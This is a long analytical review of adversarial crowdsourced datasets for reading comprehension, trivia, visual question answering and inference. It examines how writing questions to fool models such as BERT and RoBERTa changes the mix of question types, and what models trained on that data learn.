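The increase from 7 to 18 among BERT's writers is probably real. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 to 20 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large only two or three times in 100. But the researchers compared several kinds of reasoning, which makes it more likely that one striking result would appear by chance. The difference between 7 in the standard set and 11 in the fooled set could easily be due to chance (the interval is −4 to +12), and so could the difference between 18 and 11. The two standard samples also differed, at 7 and 10, although they came from the same group of writers.

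Numerical questions were not more common in the fooled set than in the random set, as they should have been if people wrote them because they fooled BERT especially often. The best estimate is that they fooled BERT only a little more than half as often as the average question, though the data are consistent with anything from about a quarter as often to 1.3 times as often. Even 1.3 times would be a modest advantage for a type of question whose share more than doubled.

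People may instead have believed that computers were bad at numerical reasoning and kept acting on this belief after it stopped helping them fool the model. But ELECTRA's writers came from the same pool and received similar instructions, so they should have shared the belief, yet they wrote no more numerical questions than the standard group. They may have started with the same belief and dropped it sooner. The two groups may also not differ at all, because the gap between 18 and 9 is just within what chance could produce.

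Speed is another possible explanation, since a question type that fools the model less often can still pay better per hour if it takes less time to write. If the average question fools BERT 30% of the time and a numerical question 17% of the time, the numerical question would earn about 10% less under the study's bonus. It would make up for this by taking a little over 10% less time. Writers could plausibly count the items in a list or subtract two years that quickly. Timing each question type would test this.

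A few workers may also have found a trick in asking about the structure of the passage, which the instructions forbade. Some of these questions needed arithmetic. Any that got past the checks and into the sample could have raised the count of numerical questions, and three or four would be enough to matter in a sample of 100.

### What the random assignment establishes

The study randomly assigned who faced a model, so it supports the causal claim that working against a model for a bonus changed what people wrote. We can't tell which part of the setup caused the change, because people in the model groups received feedback, a bonus and slightly different instructions together.

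The matched sets also weaken the randomization a little, because the number of questions from each passage depends on how well people did after being assigned to a group. Comparing all the questions each group wrote would be a better test of the change in writing than comparing the standard and random sets.

Another weakness is that Kaushik and colleagues discarded some workers' data after the questions were written. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they can become different if researchers remove more people, or different kinds of people, from one group. This probably didn't create the main result. If the BERT and standard groups had written the same mix of questions, the researchers would have had to remove about 15% of the BERT group's questions, none of them "what" questions, to produce the gap in "what" questions. If one in five of the removed questions began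 with "what", they would have had to remove about 29%. The discards could also have hidden part of the shift, if the workers who tried hardest for the bonus had their data discarded because they wrote many invalid questions.

The claim also covers only the study's crowdworkers, who wrote questions with span answers about Wikipedia passages. Someone writing exam questions to earn a ranking or co-authorship may respond differently.

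### Later comparisons

Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) came closest to a replication in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* They randomly assigned writers to standard or adversarial collection, but asked for multiple-choice questions with four options and took passages from seven sources, from children's stories to graduate admission tests. Writers in the adversarial group earned a bonus for fooling UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets, and could submit a question anyway after three failed attempts. The researchers collected 2,170 questions from each group.

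The researchers report that the adversarial group tended to write generic questions, such as "which of the following is correct?", while the standard group wrote a more balanced mix. A generic question fits any passage, so a writer can reuse it and put all the difficulty into the answer options. The researchers also found more "how many" questions among those that were hard for models, and suggest that writers easily learn that numerical questions often fool the model.

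That last inference is weak, because "hard" questions aren't the same as adversarial ones. Sugawara and colleagues called a question hard if people's accuracy on it was at least 40 points higher than the average accuracy of eight models. About a third of the hard questions came from the standard group. In a sample the researchers labeled by hand, numerical questions were more common among the hard questions in both groups. So numerical questions were difficult for these models even when nobody was trying to fool one. This makes it more plausible that writing them helped people fool the model here than in the BERT group of the earlier study, but it doesn't show that writers learned to write them from feedback.

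The small number of writers is a bigger limitation. The researchers had 72 qualified workers, 36 for each method, but only 49 took part. Each could write up to 250 questions, so nine people could have written all the questions in one group. A couple of writers who favored generic questions could produce the difference by themselves. The groups also wrote about different passages from the same sources, since the researchers collected only one question per passage.

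UnifiedQA answered 72.4% of the valid standard questions correctly, but only 27.1% of the adversarial ones. A rough calculation suggests that most of this gap comes from giving people several tries, rather than from harder questions. If the adversarial group had written questions exactly like the standard group's, each attempt would have fooled the model 27.6% of the time, and the model would have answered three independent attempts correctly in only 38% of cases. To bring that down to 27.1%, writers needed to fool it on about 35% of attempts. The calculation assumes that each attempt is a fresh question, though in practice a writer may edit the one that just failed.

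*Models in the Loop*, by Bartolo and colleagues, reports a much larger randomized comparison, with 1,931 workers across twenty conditions, but it adds little about question types.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, offer some evidence against the idea that rewarding people for fooling a model makes their writing less varied. Their workers wrote statements that did or didn't follow from one of ten passages. Separate groups worked with no model, a fixed model, or a model retrained after each of 20 rounds. The researchers don't report assigning people to groups at random.

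After reducing the datasets to the same size, Wallace and colleagues counted about 23,300 different two-word sequences in the statements people wrote without a model, 24,800 with the fixed model and 25,600 with the retrained one. They also compared each statement with the most similar other statement in its dataset, using a score based on shared word sequences. The average score was 41.2 without a model, 41.9 with the fixed one and 39.5 with the retrained one. People who faced the fixed model used slightly more varied wording overall than people who wrote without a model, but their statements were no less similar to each other.

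This is consistent with the shift Kaushik and colleagues found. People can ask more "what" questions while using a wider vocabulary, and a dataset can contain many different words but few kinds of reasoning. Wallace and colleagues also collected hundreds of statements about each passage, which may have pushed people in every group to look for new things to write.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to write questions with or without a large language model as the adversary. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) and *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), people wrote questions to stump such models, and the researchers had the questions labeled by tactic. These labels can show what writers tried, but measuring how their writing changed would also require questions from similar people who faced no model.

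## Does the shift depend on which model the writers face?

The shift depends partly on the model. Adversarial questions asked for dates less often than standard questions did, whichever of four reading-comprehension models the writers faced. Other changes varied with the model. The clearest example is comparison questions, which were fairly common against one model and rare against two others.

### One procedure, three models

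In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues ran the same procedure against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and kept 12,000 questions from each run. They took the passages from SQuAD, so they could compare the new questions with the ones people had already written about the same passages.

| | SQuAD | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | – | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Longest run of words shared with the passage (mean) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
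| Words per question | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Words per answer | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Questions requiring a comparison (sample of 100) | – | 11% | 1% | 3% |

The move away from the passage's wording depends little on which of the three models people faced. Most of the change was between SQuAD and the questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF, a gap too large to be chance. The longest run of words shared with the passage fell from 3.0 in SQuAD to 2.2 against BiDAF, and then only to 2.0 against RoBERTa.

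The adversarial sets also had fewer "when" and "how" questions than SQuAD and more "which", "where" and "why" questions. Fewer answers were dates, names or numbers, and more were common nouns or verb phrases. Bartolo and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to match answers to question words, such as dates to "when".

Questions that need outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning became more common as the models got stronger. One writer, given a passage that lists the four stars of the film *Stormy Monday*, asked which musician appeared in it. The reader has to know that Sting is a musician, because that isn't in the passage. Rewording a sentence may be enough to fool a weak model, but writers who face a stronger one need another method.

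### Comparison questions and BiDAF

Comparison questions are an exception to this pattern. They were most common against BiDAF, the weakest model, which suggests that BiDAF was particularly weak at them and that the mix of questions reflects this.

Bartolo and colleagues support this explanation with scores on DROP, where 60% of the questions they sampled required a comparison. After training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, BiDAF scored an F1 of 8.6 on DROP, BERT 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. BiDAF also did much worse on SQuAD, scoring 54.3 against about 83 for the other two, so its low DROP score alone isn't enough to show a particular weakness with comparisons. But BiDAF's DROP score was only 16% of its SQuAD score, compared with 35% for BERT and 48% for RoBERTa.

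This evidence is partly circular, though, because DROP also used BiDAF as its adversary. BiDAF would therefore do badly on DROP even if it handled comparisons no worse than other questions.

The samples are also small. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 11 against 1 about once in 200 comparisons, and one as wide as 11 against 3 about once in 20. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is too small to distinguish from chance at this sample size. Bartolo and colleagues used 13 labels, so a large gap on one of them is less surprising than if they had predicted it.

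If the gap is real, it seems to come at least partly from what people wrote, not just from which questions the researchers kept. People fooled BiDAF in 59.4% of attempts, and 11% of those successes were comparison questions, so comparisons made up at least 6.5% of all attempts against it. Against BERT, successful comparisons made up only about 0.5% of attempts. If people had tried comparisons equally often against both models, BERT would have had to answer at least 93% of them correctly, which seems too high for a model that did so poorly on DROP.

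So people probably tried fewer comparisons against BERT. However, one question in 100 is a rough estimate. If the true share were 5%, which the sample allows, selection could explain the gap without any change in what people wrote, because BERT would need to answer only about 64% of comparisons correctly.

Bartolo and colleagues also don't report randomly assigning people to models, so some of the difference could have come from a few people who liked comparison questions and happened to work mostly on the BiDAF run.

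### How good a baseline is SQuAD?

SQuAD isn't a randomized control group either. Different people wrote its questions several years earlier. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested they spend about four minutes per passage, whereas writers in *Beat the AI* took 9 to 12. Only 752 of 1,386 workers passed the screening for *Beat the AI*, and the researchers later removed another 99 for poor work. More careful people with more time might have written less literal questions even without a model.

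The instruction to avoid the passage's words is a weaker explanation than it seems. SQuAD's interface showed almost the same reminder above every paragraph, yet its questions still shared a run of three words with the passage on average. The reminder may have worked better in *Beat the AI*, where people had a reason to follow it, but if so, the model and the reward still played a part.

The differences among the three adversarial sets are better evidence than their differences from SQuAD, because all three runs had the same instructions, screening and pool of passages. However, the practice task against BiDAF could have made the three sets more alike.

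### More varied or narrower?

Bartolo and colleagues call the adversarial questions "overall more diverse" than SQuAD's, and they don't conclude that writers narrowed their questions to a few weaknesses. Fewer of the adversarial questions used the usual question words, and their lengths varied more. Questions about time and space that went beyond stated facts were rare in SQuAD and made up a small but noticeable share of the adversarial sets.

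This fairly describes the difference from SQuAD. But more than half of the questions in the SQuAD sample had literally stated answers, so almost any move away from that type would make the mix more even.

The evidence is less clear for answers. Common noun phrases, already SQuAD's largest category at 31.8%, became more frequent, while dates, numbers and names, which together made up 52.4% of SQuAD's answers, became less frequent. The mix of answers could have become more or less even, depending on the size of these changes.

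Sugawara and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their randomized study, where adversarial writers concentrated on a few types, such as generic and numerical questions. The results may differ because they told all writers, including the standard group, to make questions challenging, and gave questions about a single simple fact as examples of what not to write. The standard group therefore didn't produce the large share of literal questions found in SQuAD, which left less room for adversarial writers to shift away from them.

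A more varied set of questions can also match the target distribution less closely. Bartolo and colleagues applied the same labels to NaturalQuestions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, and found that 42% had an answer stated almost word for word. A benchmark for such questions would need far more literal ones than the 8% in the BiDAF set, even though adding them would reduce its variety.

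### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

*Beat the AI* found fewer numeric answers and fewer "how" questions when people wrote to fool a model than in SQuAD. Kaushik and colleagues found more numerical reasoning in questions from people who faced BERT, and more "how" questions from those who faced ELECTRA. These findings conflict less than they seem to.

For numbers, the studies mostly measured different things, the type of answer in one case and the type of reasoning in the other. The two are likely to differ in the span format, where the writer has to highlight the answer in the passage. If a question requires subtracting two years, the result usually doesn't appear in the passage, so the writer can't highlight it. The writer can instead ask which of two events lasted longer, which requires the same subtraction but has a name as its answer.

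The adversary may matter too, although the contrast between BERT and ELECTRA in numerical reasoning could be due to chance.

The disagreement about "how" questions may not exist. Kaushik and colleagues counted 101 (6.9%) in the standard set for ELECTRA and 126 (8.7%) in the random set. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to +3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no change. "How" also covers very different questions, such as "How many people died?", which needs a number, and "How did the fire start?", which needs an explanation. The fall in numeric answers in *Beat the AI* suggests that its question writers mainly dropped "how many" questions, though only a separate count could confirm this.

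The passages differed as well. Kaushik and colleagues used the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, which usually give an overview with names and dates. SQuAD's paragraphs come from anywhere in an article and are at least 500 characters long, so more of them describe a process or an argument. Sugawara and colleagues found that the passage affects which questions people write against a model. Their adversarial writers wrote more numerical questions for passages with many numbers and tended to write questions about logic for technical passages.

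Both studies found that writers asked for dates less often when trying to fool a model. This held for BiDAF, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which differ in strength and design, probably because all four were good at finding dates. The agreement is therefore still compatible with writers responding to the model they faced.

### Trivia questions against a search engine and a neural network

The four models above all did the same task. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2019), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues compared two very different kinds of system on trivia questions. They worked with people who write questions for Quizbowl, a competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get progressively easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

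Writers wrote 807 questions to fool a search system that looked for past questions and Wikipedia pages with matching words, and 406 to fool a neural network trained on about 110,000 past questions to predict answers. They saw the system's top five guesses change as they typed, and the interface highlighted the words that had most influenced those guesses.

For example, a writer working on a question about Johannes Brahms first named Karl Ferdinand Pohl in a clue. The system found the answer because Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The writer then replaced the name with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna, and the system guessed Chopin.

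Writers removed familiar names more often when they faced the search system. On average, 46% of the names in ordinary Quizbowl questions also appeared in past questions with the same answer. That share fell to 35% in questions written against the search system, but only to 44% in those written against the neural network. The search system depended on specific words, so removing a name made the answer harder for it to find. The neural network was more sensitive to changes in phrasing.

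This difference probably reflects what people wrote more than which questions were kept, because writers could submit a question even if it hadn't fooled the system. But the choice of system may not account for the whole difference. The researchers don't report assigning writers to systems at random, and all the questions written against the neural network came from a second round, for which the training data had been enlarged.

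The researchers looked through the editing history of 100 adversarial questions and labeled the tactics writers used. A question could have more than one label.

| Tactic | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Rewording a familiar clue | 38% |
| Adding a clue that past questions and Wikipedia lack | 26% |
| Requiring several steps of reasoning | 25% |
| Combining familiar clues | 15% |
| Suggesting the wrong kind of answer | 7% |
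| Logic or arithmetic | 5% |

The table combines questions written against both systems and has no column for ordinary questions, so it can't show how the mix shifted. But the researchers explain why one tactic worked differently on the two systems. The search system largely ignored unfamiliar clues, but they could mislead the neural network. For instance, the neural network recognized a question about Tiananmen Square from the name of a newspaper, and then failed once the writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", the joking name of a poster of Communist leaders.

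Questions written against the search system were hard for both systems, while those written against the neural network left the search system largely unaffected. An earlier paper also called *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2018) used only the search system as an adversary. Its questions reduced the accuracy of two neural networks by more percentage points than they reduced the search system's, although the writers had never seen the networks' answers. Writers who adapt to one system can therefore find weaknesses that others share.

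### Questions about images

The largest shift in question types comes from a different task, answering questions about photographs. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, workers asked questions about a photograph, trying to fool the model that had won a 2020 competition on this task. The researchers compared the questions that fooled the model with those in VQA v2, the standard benchmark for the task.

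| Type of answer | VQA v2, test | Adversarial, test | VQA v2, validation | Adversarial, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38.4% | 17.9% | 37.7% | 17.9% |
| Number | 12.3% | 41.9% | 11.5% | 31.8% |
| Other | 49.3% | 40.2% | 50.8% | 50.3% |

The rise in numbers fits earlier findings that models for this task were bad at counting. The model also struggled to read text in images, and a text-recognition program could find the answer in the picture for about 15% of the adversarial validation questions. The fall in yes/no questions needs no special explanation, because a model that knows nothing about the picture can get about half of them right by guessing.

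An instruction to write hard questions is unlikely to be the main cause of the shift, because writers for the original VQA dataset were also asked for questions that a "smart robot" probably couldn't answer. They had no live model to test their questions on.

Selection could account for a lot of the increase. For selection alone to raise the share of number questions from 12.3% to 41.9%, the model would have to miss them 3.4 times as often as the average question. That is impossible at the study's checked fooling rate of 37.7%, because the model would have to miss more than 100% of them. But the study also reports about five tries per success, which implies a fooling rate of only about 19%. At that rate, the model would have to miss about 65% of number questions, which is possible. Writers probably asked more number questions as well, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

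The share of number questions also differs by ten percentage points between the validation and test sets, although the adversary and the procedure were the same. The images probably don't explain this, since the share in ordinary questions about the two sets of images differs by less than one point. Different people may have written the two sets, or the same people may have changed their approach over time. Either way, differences of this size can arise without a change of model, which is a reason for caution about the comparison questions in *Beat the AI*.

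### Do stronger adversaries make questions harder for people?

In *Beat the AI*, people did worse on questions written against stronger models. In the table, answerable questions are those that passed the human check, and human scores are a randomly chosen worker's scores on those questions.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human exact match, validation | 63.0% | 59.2% | 58.1% |
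| Human exact match, test | 62.6% | 63.9% | 58.7% |
| Human F1, validation | 76.9% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Human F1, test | 78.5% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

When the two sets are combined, human exact match is about four points lower on questions written against RoBERTa than on those written against BiDAF, a difference that chance would not easily produce. The difference between BiDAF and BERT is small and changes direction between the sets.

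People may write worse or more obscure questions when the model is stronger, but selection could also explain the fall in answerability. Nonsensical or mislabeled questions fool strong and weak models alike, while a stronger model answers more of the good questions correctly, so bad questions make up a larger share of those that fool it.

Multiplying the share of unanswerable questions by the fooling rate gives their share of all attempts, assuming every unanswerable question fooled the model. That share was 7.2% against BiDAF, 6.9% against BERT and 7.6% against RoBERTa. People may have written unanswerable questions at about the same rate against each model, while the stronger models filtered out more of the answerable ones by answering them correctly.

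Other studies have found mixed results on whether adversarial questions are harder for people. Sugawara and colleagues found that human accuracy was 85.7% on valid adversarial questions and 89.0% on standard ones. In the trivia study by Wallace and colleagues, experienced players correctly answered 89.7% of 60 adversarial questions and 84.2% of 60 questions from a high school championship. That difference could be due to chance, but the players also interrupted earlier on adversarial questions, with 42% of the text remaining, compared with 28% on the championship questions. In the image study, people agreed with each other more often on adversarial questions than on ordinary ones.

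The rules for writing and checking questions probably explain much of this. Quizbowl writers were experienced, ended each question with an easy clue, and didn't have to fool the system, so bad questions had no advantage. In the image study, at least two people had to confirm that a question was valid before the researchers collected answers to it. Questions that ask for a count may also leave less room for disagreement than open ones.

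Questions that are easier for people than for one generation of models may not be easier for people than for newer models. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) scored the trivia set by how much more likely skilled people were than skilled models to answer its questions correctly, adjusting for ambiguous questions and for how well each question separated strong from weak answerers. The score fell sharply between 2020 and 2024 as newer models were added, to 0.13, which still slightly favored people.

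## What do models learn from these questions, and what happens over many rounds?

Models trained on adversarial questions usually do better on other adversarial questions and worse on ordinary ones. This suggests the two kinds of question differ in ways that affect what a model learns. But this is only indirect evidence about question types, because adversarial training sets can also differ in wording, difficulty and the number of wrong answers they contain. In one small study, collecting data over many rounds and updating the model each time produced better training data, but there is little evidence that this makes the mix of question types more even.

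### Training in the randomized study

Kaushik and colleagues trained three models on the standard, random and fooled sets from their BERT comparison, which each have about 11,300 training questions. They tested the models on the questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 datasets from MRQA, a 2019 contest that tested question-answering models on new kinds of data. The table gives RoBERTa's exact match, averaged over ten training runs. The last row is calculated from their figures.

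| Test set | Trained on standard | Trained on random | Trained on fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the AI, written against BiDAF | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| Beat the AI, written against BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| Beat the AI, written against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| Average of the 11 MRQA sets other than DROP | 45.7 | 43.0 | 38.3 |

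RoBERTa did much better on all three adversarial sets after training on adversarial questions. On the 12 MRQA sets, training on the fooled set gave worse results than training on the standard set on all but DROP, and training on the random set gave worse results on nine.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. This fits the gains on *Beat the AI*, where the random set is about as useful as the fooled set, but not the losses on ordinary questions. There, RoBERTa loses an average of 2.6 points between the standard and random sets, a difference that mainly reflects what people chose to write. It loses another 4.7 points between the random and fooled sets, so keeping only the questions that fooled the model accounts for almost two thirds of the total loss.

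Wrongly highlighted answers may explain part of that second step. They end up in the fooled set unless someone catches them, and Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions. Training on wrong answers could hurt a model regardless of the mix of question types.

The gains aren't universal either. When the researchers trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, it did as well on the questions written against BiDAF after training on the standard set as it did after training on the random set. ELECTRA gained nothing on *Beat the AI* from training on questions that people had written to fool it.

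### Why is DROP an exception?

DROP has many numerical and comparison questions, and people who faced BERT wrote more numerical questions than the standard group. RoBERTa may have done better on DROP because it was trained on more numerical questions.

Several other results fit this explanation poorly. RoBERTa also gained about 7 points on DROP from the random set written against ELECTRA, although the people writing against ELECTRA asked no more numerical questions than the standard group. BERT gained nothing, scoring 14.6 after training on the standard set and 14.4 after the random set. RoBERTa reached 34.7 after training on about 11,300 questions that people had typed into Google with no model to fool, which is as well as it did after training on the fooled set. The standard set may therefore have been unusually poor preparation for DROP.

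DROP is itself an adversarial dataset, so its questions may resemble other adversarial questions in ways unrelated to numbers, such as sharing fewer words with the passage.

### Questions from stronger adversaries

Bartolo and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions from each of their three adversarial sets, or on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 on three test sets.

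| Training questions | SQuAD | NaturalQuestions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

RoBERTa did worse on SQuAD after training on questions written against stronger adversaries. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that stronger adversaries push people to write questions less like SQuAD's, and that the drop may also be partly due to the model being trained, which may not be able to learn much from questions designed to beat it. BiDAF's results support the second explanation. Its F1 on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to about 20 after training on any of the adversarial sets, while the same sets lowered RoBERTa's F1 by between 3 and 11 points. The size of the drop therefore doesn't directly measure how far the questions have shifted.

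Testing on SQuAD also favors models trained on it, because the training and test questions come from the same project. NaturalQuestions, the collection of Google searches, is a more neutral test. On it, RoBERTa scored about as well after training on questions written against RoBERTa as after training on SQuAD, and it scored best after training on questions written against BiDAF. Questions written against a model seem to have prepared RoBERTa better for ordinary questions in general than for SQuAD.

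Most of the improvement on DROP must have come from something other than comparison questions. These questions were much rarer in the sample written against BERT than in the one written against BiDAF, yet training on the BERT set raised RoBERTa's DROP score by 13 points, compared with 16 for the BiDAF set.

The pattern on SQuAD appears again in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), where a language model wrote the questions. The researchers trained it on SQuAD or on one of the sets from *Beat the AI*, and had it write a question for each of about 87,600 answers that people had chosen. They then trained RoBERTa on the generated questions. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD was 82.6 after training on SQuAD-style questions, and 80.4, 80.2 and 77.9 after training on questions in the style of the three adversarial sets, from weakest adversary to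 strongest.

The answers were the same each time, so this loss can't come from writers choosing different things to ask about. It is less than half the loss with human-written questions, perhaps because part of that original loss came from the choice of answers. However, the adversarial-style questions had more errors. In samples of 30, 90% of the SQuAD-style questions were valid, compared with 70% to 77% of the adversarial-style ones.

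### Weaknesses that models share

Training on questions written against a weak model helps with questions written against a strong model almost as much as training on the strong model's own set. RoBERTa's F1 on the questions written against it was 22.1 after training on SQuAD, 39.9 after training on questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Much of what RoBERTa learned must therefore be common to all three adversarial sets. This fits the finding that most of the shift away from the passage's wording was already present in the questions written against the weakest model.

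Some questions fool a model only because of chance differences in its training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original model had failed on all the questions written to fool it, but the retrained copies got 19.7% of those in the validation set exactly right. A writer who adapts closely to one copy may therefore partly be learning quirks that another copy doesn't have.

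### Does adding ordinary questions repair the loss?

The loss on SQuAD disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added SQuAD's full training set of 87,599 questions to the 10,000 adversarial ones. RoBERTa's F1 was 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone and between 86.5 and 86.7 with any of the adversarial sets added. This is not very surprising, because the model was now trained on almost nine SQuAD questions for every adversarial one and tested on SQuAD.

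Ordinary questions seem to protect a model's performance on similar questions more than on other kinds. In the randomized study, Kaushik and colleagues combined each set with 23,100 questions from their original Google data. On a test set from the same source, the combined sets gave almost equal results, between 72.6 and 73.0. On NewsQA, the gap remained. RoBERTa scored 44.2 with the standard questions added, 41.6 with the random ones and 33.9 with the fooled ones.

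In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie and colleagues found a similar recovery on the statements task. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI, a standard inference benchmark, after training on standard data alone, 83.5% after training on adversarial data alone, and 92.6% after training on both. The standard data were almost six times as large as the adversarial data, which explains some of the difference between the first two scores.

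### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Training on adversarial data makes a model harder to fool. In the work on synthetic questions, crowdworkers fooled the best model trained with those questions 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the best model trained without them. If researchers then ask writers to fool the improved model, the writers have a reason to look for new weaknesses. After enough rounds, the collected questions might cover most of what the task requires, even if each round is narrow.

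Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in their 20-round study of natural language inference. They used ten passages so that a model could improve quickly between rounds. The passages came from Project Gutenberg, a library of free older books, and included science, biography, history and fiction. One group of workers had no model, another faced a fixed RoBERTa, and a third faced a retrained RoBERTa.

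Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in all. Other workers labeled every statement without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers kept those on which all three, or at least four out of five, agreed. This left about 7,700 from the group without a model, 7,100 from the group with the fixed model and 6,900 from the group with the retrained model.

For each group, the researchers trained a model on everything the group had written up to a given round. They tested it on about 980 statements that eight researchers had written about the same passages without a model. Standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After that, more standard data helped little, while both adversarial collections kept improving the model. By round 20, the model trained on data from the retrained adversary was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard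 data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on data from the fixed adversary scored in between, and people scored 93.2%.

All three differences between the models were statistically significant. But the test treats the three collections as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change with other writers, and each collection came from only 104 to 121 workers.

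The standard data's early lead fits what Kaushik and colleagues found in a single round. A small set of difficult, unusual examples may be hard to learn from, while a larger set may contain enough of them for a model to learn what they have in common. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much as standard ones, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value because extra standard statements stopped helping.

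The data themselves offer some clues to the difference.

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the closest other statement | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Words per statement | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Statements with over 90% of their words in the passage: share that follow from it | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

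The similarity scores fit the argument about incentives, which is that a trick keeps working on a fixed model but may stop working once the model is retrained. The gap between the fixed and retrained models is statistically significant, but the fixed model trails standard collection by only 0.7 points.

In both adversarial collections, the labels were also harder to predict from wording alone. People phrase true and false statements differently, so a model given only the statement, without the passage, could predict the label correctly for 75.4% of standard statements. For adversarial statements, the figure was about 70%.

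The fooling rate against the fixed model stayed roughly level over the 20 rounds, so there is no sign that the workers as a group got better at fooling it. Individual workers could still have improved, because people joined and left along the way.

These results don't show that more rounds broaden a narrow mix of question types. Wallace and colleagues measured wording and sentence structure but didn't count kinds of reasoning. Their test statements were also meant to be challenging and to cover many kinds of inference, which may have favored the adversarial data. The same pattern appeared on a second test set, which pooled held-out statements from all three groups, but two of those groups were adversarial.

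The advantage was smaller outside the original setting. ALBERT, a newer model that nobody had tried to fool, reached 85.8% accuracy with data from the retrained adversary, compared with 83.1% with standard data, or about 16% fewer errors. On two outside test sets, none of the three collections changed the model's accuracy much. After 20 rounds, the extra variety helped with new statements about the ten passages but not with statements about other texts.

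### Reasoning types in Adversarial NLI

Adversarial NLI had only three rounds, but researchers labeled the reasoning in each. People tried to fool BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models, trained partly on the earlier rounds, in the next two. The verified fooling rate on Wikipedia passages fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third.

Nie and colleagues analyzed 500 examples per round and found that the share involving numerical reasoning fell from 38% to 32% and then to 10%, although their text gives 17% for the last round. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert label all 3,200 examples in the development sets, each of which could belong to several categories. A second expert labeled 200 of them and agreed with the first on 92% of the decisions about the main categories.

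| Type of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 40% |
| Basic, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 42% |
| Working out what a word or name refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 33% |
| Tricky, such as wordplay and implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 26% |
| Outside knowledge and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 73% |

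Williams and colleagues offer an explanation for the fall in numerical reasoning examples. If BERT was weak at numerical reasoning, people would use it often in round 1. The next model would train on those examples and improve, so fewer numerical examples would fool it and enter the later sets. On this account, repeated rounds correct the mix by themselves, because a type of example that is overused in one round fools later models less often.

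But round 3 also introduced new kinds of text. In rounds 1 and 2, every passage came from Wikipedia, whose articles often open with dates. In round 3, only 200 of the 1,200 labeled examples were based on Wikipedia, and the rest came from sources such as fiction, news and how-to guides. Williams and colleagues report that 39.7% of all Wikipedia examples were numerical, compared with 3.5% of those based on fiction, and they warn that the type of text probably has a large effect on their results.

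Their figures allow a direct check, shown in the last column of the table. The three rounds included 2,200 Wikipedia examples, so about 873 were numerical. Rounds 1 and 2 account for 793 of these, which leaves about 80 of the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, or 40%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. So numerical reasoning didn't become noticeably rarer on Wikipedia passages, even after two rounds of training on such examples, and the new texts can explain the fall in the overall figure.

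The model learned something about numbers. On numerical reasoning examples from round 2, a RoBERTa model from the round 3 group gave the correct label an average probability of 0.50, higher than for any other type. Yet numerical examples were as common as before among the Wikipedia examples that fooled that group. People may have tried them more often or found harder versions. We can't tell which from the development sets, because they contain only the attempts that succeeded.

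Other types did change on Wikipedia passages. Basic inferences rose by about 10 points between the first two rounds, and examples that need outside knowledge rose by about 10 points between the second and third. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. The move from BERT to RoBERTa could have caused the first change. The second is better evidence that repeated rounds can shift the mix of types, because the adversaries in rounds 2 and 3 differed mainly in their training data.

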